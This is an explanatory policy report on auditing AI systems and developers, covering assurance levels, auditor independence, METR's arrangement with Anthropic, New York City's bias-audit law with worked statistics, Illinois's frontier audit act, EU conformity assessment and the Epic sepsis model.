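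Auditors can also work at the developer's offices, on machines the developer controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites on a similar principle. Casper and colleagues argue that legal duties of confidentiality could reduce the risk from auditors to about that from employees. They add that employees may be the greater danger to trade secrets, because rival firms regularly recruit them.

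The auditor's tests should be kept confidential as well as the developer's secrets, since a developer who can watch the tests can prepare for them. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested software meant to protect both sides' secrets during an evaluation, though only on small systems that weren't in real use. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason, as is established practice in financial auditing.

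### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor could check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. They range from the first level, where the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it, to the fourth, where the auditor assumes that the company may be cheating.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor can conclude | What could still be wrong | Feasible when (January 2026 estimate) |
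| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries, output probabilities, safety filters on and off, a few internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that take skill to draw out; staff who don't follow the written policy; any concealment | Already, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of training logs, incident records, interviews across the company | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules in the cases examined | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
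| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it wants to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

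They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They intend AAL-4 for arms-control agreements, for example if the United States and China ever needed to verify each other's safety commitments. At the start of 2026, they judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The dates in the table depend on large investments in research.

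The paper estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year, though it describes these estimates as very uncertain.

A level describes the auditor's confidence and isn't a grade for the company. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible, and a clean AAL-1 report shows fairly little. The sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Without the words "three-week" and "found no evidence", this would be a much stronger claim.

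The levels are most useful as a checklist for finding the weakest part of an arrangement. Each level covers time, access, methods and independence, but a real contract may combine elements from different levels. An auditor could have AAL-3 access to documents but only three weeks to read them, and calling this an AAL-3 audit would be misleading.

### Who pays, who chooses and who can stop publication

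Access is little use if the auditor is afraid to report what they find. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's payment must not depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor who wants to be rehired or keep their access still has a reason to be lenient. Letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

A common safeguard is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other fields often set the threshold at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Frontier AI has so few companies that an auditor might struggle to stay below these thresholds. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the December 2026 White House agreement, all paying the same fee, would get about 17% of its income from each.

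Expertise is scarce too, and many of the people who understand frontier models hold shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and make everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They would normally require a gap between working for a company and auditing it. If that left too few experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical job under someone else. The auditor should disclose this compromise in the report.

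The proposal requires funding for AAL-3 audits to come from somewhere other than the company being audited, and it called for progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026. METR already takes no payment from Anthropic for some of its work, and it reports raising about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026. An auditor that the company doesn't pay can still depend on it if the company can withdraw access at any time.

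Whoever commissions an audit should also settle the terms of publication in advance. The contract needs to specify whether the auditee can block the report, which passages it can remove, and whether the auditor may tell readers that something is missing. It also makes sense to ask who will see the full version. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could get a summary or redacted report while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, gets everything.

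### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's work with AI developers shows how much these terms can vary. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* asks people not to describe that work as auditing, partly because METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

Access later improved. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report. In these reviews, METR mainly checked a document that Anthropic had written.

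On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the purpose is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance,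 which include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

These are good terms by the standards of the field. The right to comment on redactions is especially useful because a company that redacts something embarrassing by calling it "architecture" risks having METR say so.

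Anthropic had much wider redaction rights over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out three weeks later and estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

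Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment that took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay them but let them use its models for free. The assessment resembles AAL-2 in length and access, but an outside reader has to take most of it on trust.

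Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, ran into this problem when he asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report. Anthropic refused on 4 December 2026. Writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that the missing information could accelerate other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for keeping the material from the public, but not from a committee that would hold it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

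Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic's reason for secrecy concerns competitors, and a parliamentary committee isn't a competitor. The company could reasonably worry about leaks, but it could try to address that risk through the terms on which the committee sees the report.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objected to the whole idea in September, before Anthropic announced the detailed terms. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. As evidence of closeness, he cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He suggests that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to step aside.

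The ban on vetoes addresses part of this, since METR can at least publish an unwelcome conclusion. It doesn't address the point about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for a regulator with legal powers over the bank. METR can report a problem but can't order Anthropic to fix it. This may be acceptable for checking what a company says about itself, but it would be a poor basis for enforcing a rule.

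### Auditing before the methods are settled

A different objection is that nobody, however independent, yet knows how to do some of this work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk that humans lose control of AI. Companies don't make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. They report scores on tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on those tests.

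Brundage and colleagues would reply that even a limited outside assessment is better evidence than a company's assessment of itself, and that auditors will learn by doing the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

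Cotra's objection is strongest against audits that publish a verdict but keep the evidence secret. The public can accept a financial auditor's opinion without seeing the company's books, because the accounting rules are public and other accountants would apply them in roughly the same way. No such rules exist for judging loss of control, so experts need to see the reasoning and argue with it. Redactions therefore do more damage here than in accounting. An auditor without settled methods should negotiate hardest for the right to publish evidence, and should probably call the result an assessment.

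In September 2026 California enacted two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that together provide for a registry of AI auditors and for independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that check AI systems or their developers. The legislation distinguishes a minimum compliance standard from an advanced safety standard. A buyer who hears that a Californian verifier has approved a system should ask which standard it met, since a developer could meet the minimum and still fall well short of the advanced one.

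## Testing compliance with a rule

The most familiar kind of audit checks whether a developer or deployer has met a standard. Many AI rules leave out something the auditor needs to reach a verdict, such as a pass mark or a clear statement of which systems they cover. These gaps complicate what should be the easiest kind of audit, since a legislature or regulator has already written the criterion.

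### From a legal text to a verdict

The auditor first has to work out what the rule covers and whom it binds. For the hypothetical CV-ranking tool, New York City's hiring law binds the employer that uses the tool, while the EU's AI Act places most duties on the company that developed it. An auditor working for the developer could correctly report that the developer has met all its duties even if all its customers in New York are breaking the city's law.

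Next, the auditor splits the rule into requirements that can be checked one at a time. "Publish the audit results before using the tool" contains three: the results are on the employer's website, they include every figure the rule requires, and they were posted before the employer started using the tool. Each needs its own evidence. A screenshot from today shows that the results are online but not when they were posted, so the auditor would also want a dated archive copy.

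The auditor then gathers evidence and decides separately whether each requirement was met. The report should list every deviation, even if the overall verdict is favourable, because a reader may care more about a missing notice than the auditor did. It should also list any requirements for which the auditor couldn't reach a decision.

How hard it is to test compliance depends on the kind of rule. Some rules limit outcomes, such as the gap between men's and women's selection rates, while others prescribe a process, such as assessing a model's risks before release. An outcome rule is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, but testing it requires an agreed measure and enough data. A process rule can cover dangers that nobody knows how to measure yet, though a company can follow every step and still release a harmful system.

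### New York City's bias audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from screening people with an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

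The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer may still choose and pay the auditor.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined this phrase in rules that took effect on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same CV-ranking tool with the same settings, but only one would need an audit if the other gave more weight to a recruiter's opinion.

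For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. The auditor must also count the people whose sex or race is unknown. A group that makes up less than 2% of the data may be left out of the impact ratios, as long as the summary gives the reason, the group's number of applicants and its selection rate.

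Suppose two employers use the tool, and the smaller one has a tenth as many applicants:

| | Larger employer | Smaller employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men selected | 60 of 200 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Women selected | 40 of 200 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 | 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 |
| p-value | About 0.02 | About 0.47 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.47 to 0.94 | 0.22 to 2.0 |

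The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the tool really selected men and women at the same rate. For the larger employer, the usual test divides the gap by its standard error:

z = 0.10 / √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 2.31

Here 0.25 is the selection rate for men and women together. A z of 2.31 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, so a gap this large is unlikely to arise by chance. For an employer with 20 applicants in each group, z falls to 0.73, and a gap this large would arise by chance nearly half the time. The impact ratio is the same for both employers, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

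Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal enforcement agencies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Both employers' ratios are well below 0.8. But even the larger employer's figures don't show that the tool's true ratio is below 0.8, since the confidence interval reaches 0.94. The p-value of 0.02 is evidence against a ratio of exactly 1, not against a ratio of 0.8 or higher.

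The calculation is different for tools that score candidates. The auditor must find the median score of all applicants and calculate the share of each group that scored above it. This can miss a disparity at the cutoff the employer actually uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

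### What counts as enough data, and what counts as passing

The auditor must normally use historical data, which are records of the tool assessing real candidates. The records can come from several employers that use the same tool, but an employer that has used it before may rely on these pooled records only if it contributed its own. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", an employer can use test data, which is any other data. The summary must then explain how the auditor got the test data.

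The rules don't define "statistically significant", and the phrase doesn't quite make sense here, because it describes a finding rather than an audit. Choosing a presumption would solve only part of the problem. If the phrase means that the data must show a significant gap between groups, an employer whose tool treats men and women identically would never have enough data, however many people applied, and could keep using test data indefinitely.

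A more sensible reading is that there must be enough data to detect a gap worth worrying about. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between selection rates of 30% and 24%, a ratio of 0.8, an auditor needs about 860 men and 860 women. The larger employer in the example has far too few applicants on this reading, although its gap was statistically significant. It is also unclear whether the requirement applies to every group, since an employer might have thousands of applicants but only a dozen Native American women among them.

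The city gives examples but no numerical threshold. In its examples, six months of an employment agency's records are insufficient, but three years of an employer's records are enough. Cen and Alur observe that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor can also exclude time periods, as long as the summary discloses the choice.

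The law also has no pass mark. In a worked example in the city's rules, an employer uses a tool to score applicants for "culture fit". A quarter of Asian women score above the median, compared with three quarters of Hispanic men, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The employer can publish this figure and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, though it might be breaching other discrimination laws. In effect, Local Law 144 requires employers to audit their tools, publish the results and give notice, but doesn't itself prohibit discrimination.

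A pass mark of 0.8 for every group would also be unreliable for small groups. In another of the city's examples, the lowest of one tool's 23 impact ratios is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in that group, and if it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Even if a tool gave every candidate a 50% chance of selection, a group of 17 would fall below four-fifths of that rate by luck about 17% of the time. An audit with many small groups will often contain a low ratio that means very little, and a good ratio for a group that size doesn't mean much either, so a sensible pass mark would have to take account of sample size.

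### What happened when employers had to publish

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested the law from a job seeker's point of view. In October and November 2023, they sent 155 students to the websites of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell University graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer looking for an audit report and a notice about automated tools. The researchers then checked the findings and wrote to the employers, which brought the final count to 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published a report.

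The study found no audit report for about 95% of those employers, but it can't show whether they were breaking the law. An employer without a published report may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have an audit that it decided not to publish. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer had a duty to publish one. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

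Of 386 impact ratios published in 13 different reports, only nine were below 0.8. The paper also puts the share above 0.8 at 96%, which doesn't quite match. Selective publication may explain much of this result. In a companion study, people who do such audits said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Withholding a bad audit could be a rational choice for an employer, because the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio on a public website is useful evidence for anyone suing over discrimination.

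Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Most of the difference from the earlier study probably comes from the unit being counted, since an audit with 23 ratios is included in the 53% even if only one of them is below 0.8.

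Their more worrying finding concerns missing data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, and calculated that group's selection rate if the tool had rejected all of them and if it had selected all of them. Suppose the larger employer in the earlier example also had 50 applicants of unknown sex. If they were all women, the women's rate could be anything from

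40 / 250 = 16% to 90 / 250 = 36%

That gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2 when compared with the men's 30%. When they did the same calculation for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under a deliberately extreme assumption about the unknown applicants. The share fell to 28% when they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

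Other problems suggest that some auditors made little effort. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in at least one case the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the scores contained no information about the tool. Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Employers also replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, so only people who had saved the old report could compare the years.

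Some employers' reports seemed to contain results from the same analysis. The rules allow employers to pool data, but readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer named on the report, so a job seeker reading one company's report may be looking mostly at other companies' hiring records.

### New York State audits the enforcer

The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor of public bodies, examined how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test complaints about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. They also rechecked the published audits of 32 companies that DCWP had already reviewed, and found at least 17 potential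 problems where DCWP had found one.

In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt add that the potential violations concerned the quality of audits, the independence of auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. They also report that the 32 companies came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had published audits. The recheck therefore shows that DCWP missed problems in published audits, but it doesn't measure how many employers should have published one and didn't.

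DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That isn't reassuring, because the agency relied mainly on complaints and its hotline lost most of the test complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and stronger reviews of audits. But it declined to look into why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them, citing limited resources. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive investigations and that DCWP rarely conducted them.

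Some fixes are straightforward. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any tool that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Gerchick and colleagues propose that the enforcement agency keep every audit in a public collection. With both changes, a missing audit would be evidence of a violation if someone could show that the employer used such a tool.

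### Illinois and the frontier developers

Illinois's law, SB 315, is mostly a process rule. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it during negotiations in which industry was heavily involved, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

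The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must also help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

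The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, how it secures model weights, and how it handles risks from models used only inside the company.

Annual audits start on the same date, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act. Besides the framework duty, under this section the developer must publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit doesn't extend to incident reports, which the Act covers in a separate section.

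Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though frontier AI has no settled standards or practices yet. Three industry groups opposed the bill partly because of this gap, while Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. NYU Stern replies that there is time to develop methods before 2028 and that the requirement will encourage people to develop them. This is plausible, but the law doesn't make anyone responsible for that work.

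The auditor's access covers "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The Act doesn't specifically mention running tests on the model or seeing its weights, so an auditor who wants to do either should agree on it with the developer in the contract. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Without notes, an auditor would have trouble writing a detailed report and more trouble defending it a year later.

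The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements to its compliance processes. It must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. It must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe their methods and the information they reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

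Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It can redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit.

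The developer makes these redactions, and the audit provisions give the auditor no right to comment on them, whereas METR may comment on redactions under its arrangement with Anthropic. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report either. The legislature seems to have expected that officials might obtain an unredacted copy, since it exempted any they hold from freedom-of-information requests. But when state officials ask the developer for the report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. This is a serious gap, because an official deciding whether a redaction is justified needs to see the redacted text.

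Only the Attorney General can bring a civil action to enforce the Act. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for failing to have the audit done. An earlier version of the bill, engrossed by the Illinois General Assembly, expressly penalised a developer for breaking its own framework.

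### When the developer writes the criterion

The Illinois audit mainly tests whether a developer does what its own framework commits it to do. The auditor's first task is therefore to go through the framework sentence by sentence and see what each one commits the company to. With three invented sentences, the result might look like this:

| Sentence in the framework | What the auditor can check |
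| --- | --- |
| "We test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons before release." | Whether the test happened, on which version, and whether it came before the release |
| "If a model scores above 20% on this test, our safety committee must approve extra safeguards." | The score, the committee's minutes, and whether the safeguards were running on release day |
| "We may ask outside experts for advice where appropriate." | Nothing, because the company complies whether or not it asks |

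NYU Stern found vague commitments like the last one in several published frameworks. They can perversely leave the more careful company with the worse audit report. Suppose one developer promises 20 specific tests before each release and runs 19, while another promises to test "as appropriate" and runs two. The auditor would have to consider whether the first developer's missing test is a material deviation, but would have almost no basis for objecting to the second developer's testing. The first developer's lawyers may respond by making next year's framework vaguer.

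The Act limits this somewhat. A developer can't leave out the ten topics, and if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But it only has to describe its approach to each topic, and it can accurately describe a poor one. A developer could also raise a danger threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one. The auditor should check each release decision against the framework in force on that day and list every change that weakened a commitment.

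NYU Stern defends this modest design by arguing that experts still disagree about how to measure safety, so a legislature that wrote thresholds into law in 2026 might well have chosen bad ones. The audit can also establish whether staff follow the policy that the company advertises. Outsiders can't currently check this, although they can read the policy and judge whether it is strong enough.

So a clean report would be fairly good evidence of careful conduct if the framework is strong, but if the framework is weak, it would show only that the company kept easy promises. In either case, the report would not show that the model is safe. The auditor can help readers judge the framework's strength by stating how many of its commitments were specific enough to test. The required description of methods is a good place for this. NYU Stern proposes that other states go further by setting minimum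 standards for the frameworks.

### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has nearly the opposite arrangement. Public authorities and standards bodies write the criteria, and in most cases the developer does the checking, which is called a conformity assessment. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which are mainly those for sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and those built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. General-purpose models are subject to separate rules instead.

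A CV-ranking tool counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, and its developer may assess it without any outside body. The developer checks its own quality management system and compares the tool's technical documentation with the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. It also checks that its design process matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the tool. The Act doesn't require the assessors to be separate from the team that built the tool, so some self-assessments will not be independent enough to count as audits.

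An outside body, which the EU calls a notified body, is compulsory in fewer cases:

| System | Who assesses it | Start date after the Digital Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring, education, credit and most other listed uses | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Listed biometric uses, such as identifying people at a distance, if the developer fully applies harmonised standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses | 2 December 2027 |
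| Listed biometric uses if those standards don't exist or the developer doesn't fully apply them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows them is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover, so for many systems the criterion will in practice be the standards rather than the Act. The duties for the listed uses were originally due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves them to the dates in the table. Delays in writing the standards were a main reason for the change.

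A notified body examining a biometric system can see the training and test data and run its own tests. It can also ask for access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after it has tried all other reasonable ways to verify compliance and found them insufficient. Cen and Alur take a similar approach to access. The resulting certificate for a listed use lasts up to four years, and a substantial modification of the system requires a new assessment.

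A CE mark on a CV-ranking tool sold in Europe will usually mean that the vendor has examined its own product and taken legal responsibility for the result. The mark gives a buyer some assurance, because a false declaration exposes the vendor to penalties, but an outsider may never have examined the tool. Tools already on the market before the start date are also generally exempt from the new duties until their developers significantly change the design. A buyer who wants a conformity assessment before the duties apply, or an outside audit at any time, will have to ask for it in the contract.

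## Checking what a developer claims

When a vendor assesses its own hiring tool and signs a declaration of conformity, it makes a claim that others can check. Developers also make many claims that no law requires, in advertisements, model cards and safety reports. Most claims are too vague to test as written, and no measurement can settle some of the most important ones. Checking a claim is therefore not always easier than other audits, even though the developer has already supplied the criterion.

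### Taking a claim apart

The vendor of the hypothetical CV-ranking tool advertises that top-ranked applicants stay longer in the job. To test this, an auditor needs to know whom they stay longer than, in which jobs, and which version of the tool ranked them. An exact version of the claim might be: "Among people our customers hired in 2025, those whom version 3 ranked in the top quarter were more likely than the rest to be in the same job a year later." The auditor should get the vendor to agree to this wording before testing, because otherwise a vendor that dislikes the result may say it meant something else.

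The auditor then breaks the claim into sub-claims and decides, before looking at the data, what would support or refute each one.

| Sub-claim | What the auditor does | Supports it | Counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The vendor calculated its figure correctly | Reproduces the analysis on the same records | The same figure | A different figure, or records that nobody can find |
| The result holds for employers the vendor didn't pick | Re-measures with records from other customers | A similar gap | Top-ranked hires leave just as early |
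| Version 3 ranked people before anyone hired them | Inspects dated logs | Rankings older than the job offers | Rankings that the vendor calculated afterwards |
| The gap reflects the people, not their jobs | Re-measures within each type of job | The gap remains | The gap disappears |

Reproducing a figure from the vendor's data can expose a mistake or a fabrication, but it repeats any flaw in that data. Re-measuring is more expensive and usually more informative. Inspection is the only option for facts about the past, such as when the vendor produced a ranking.

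Safety engineers call this method claims, arguments and evidence, and use it to justify the safety of facilities such as nuclear plants. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is the easiest part to overlook. Suppose top-ranked hires do stay three months longer on average. That supports the vendor's claim only if the tool isn't simply giving high ranks to people who apply for well-paid jobs, where everyone tends to stay longer. The last row of the table tests this step.

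*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) was an early statement of the method for AI. Many AI companies had published ethical principles by then, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the companies followed them. The paper asked developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning claims specific enough that evidence and argument could show them to be false. It proposed ten mechanisms to support such claims, including third-party audits, audit trails and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses.

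The effect of a failed sub-claim depends on how the sub-claims combine. The vendor's claim holds only if every row of the table holds, so one failure is enough to refute it. Other arguments offer several separate reasons for the same conclusion, which may still hold if one of them fails.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to a large share of US hospitals. It developed a model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters a lot. Epic built the model with data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model recalculated each patient's risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals used it.

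Epic's documentation reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital used the model, measured this figure again. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, which was within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

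The table converts their results to 1,000 stays. The last column shows the estimated results for the hospital if the AUC had been 0.80, roughly the middle of Epic's range, and the number of false alarms had stayed the same.

| Per 1,000 hospital stays | Measured (AUC 0.63) | If the AUC had been 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis, with an alert | 22 | 39 |
| Sepsis, missed | 44 | 27 |
| No sepsis, false alarm | 159 | 159 |
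| No sepsis, no alert | 775 | 775 |

The estimate assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width for patients with and without sepsis. This seems a reasonable approximation, since it implies that the model, with an AUC of 0.63, would detect 31% of cases, close to the measured 33%.

So the hospital got about seven false alarms for every correct alert. Even if Epic's reported AUC had been right, the hospital would have got about four, and a buyer could not have learned this from the AUC alone. Many of the correct alerts were of little use because staff had already started treatment. The model flagged patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics in only about five stays per 1,000.

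Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. This is partly fair, but changing only the alert threshold trades missed cases against false alarms and leaves the AUC the same, so improving the AUC requires changing the model.

Epic did change its sepsis model. Ross (2022), in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, reported that the company was adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and making the model rely less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. A hospital that follows this advice ends up with its own version of the model and has to measure how well that version works, because neither the Michigan result nor a good result from another hospital can show this.

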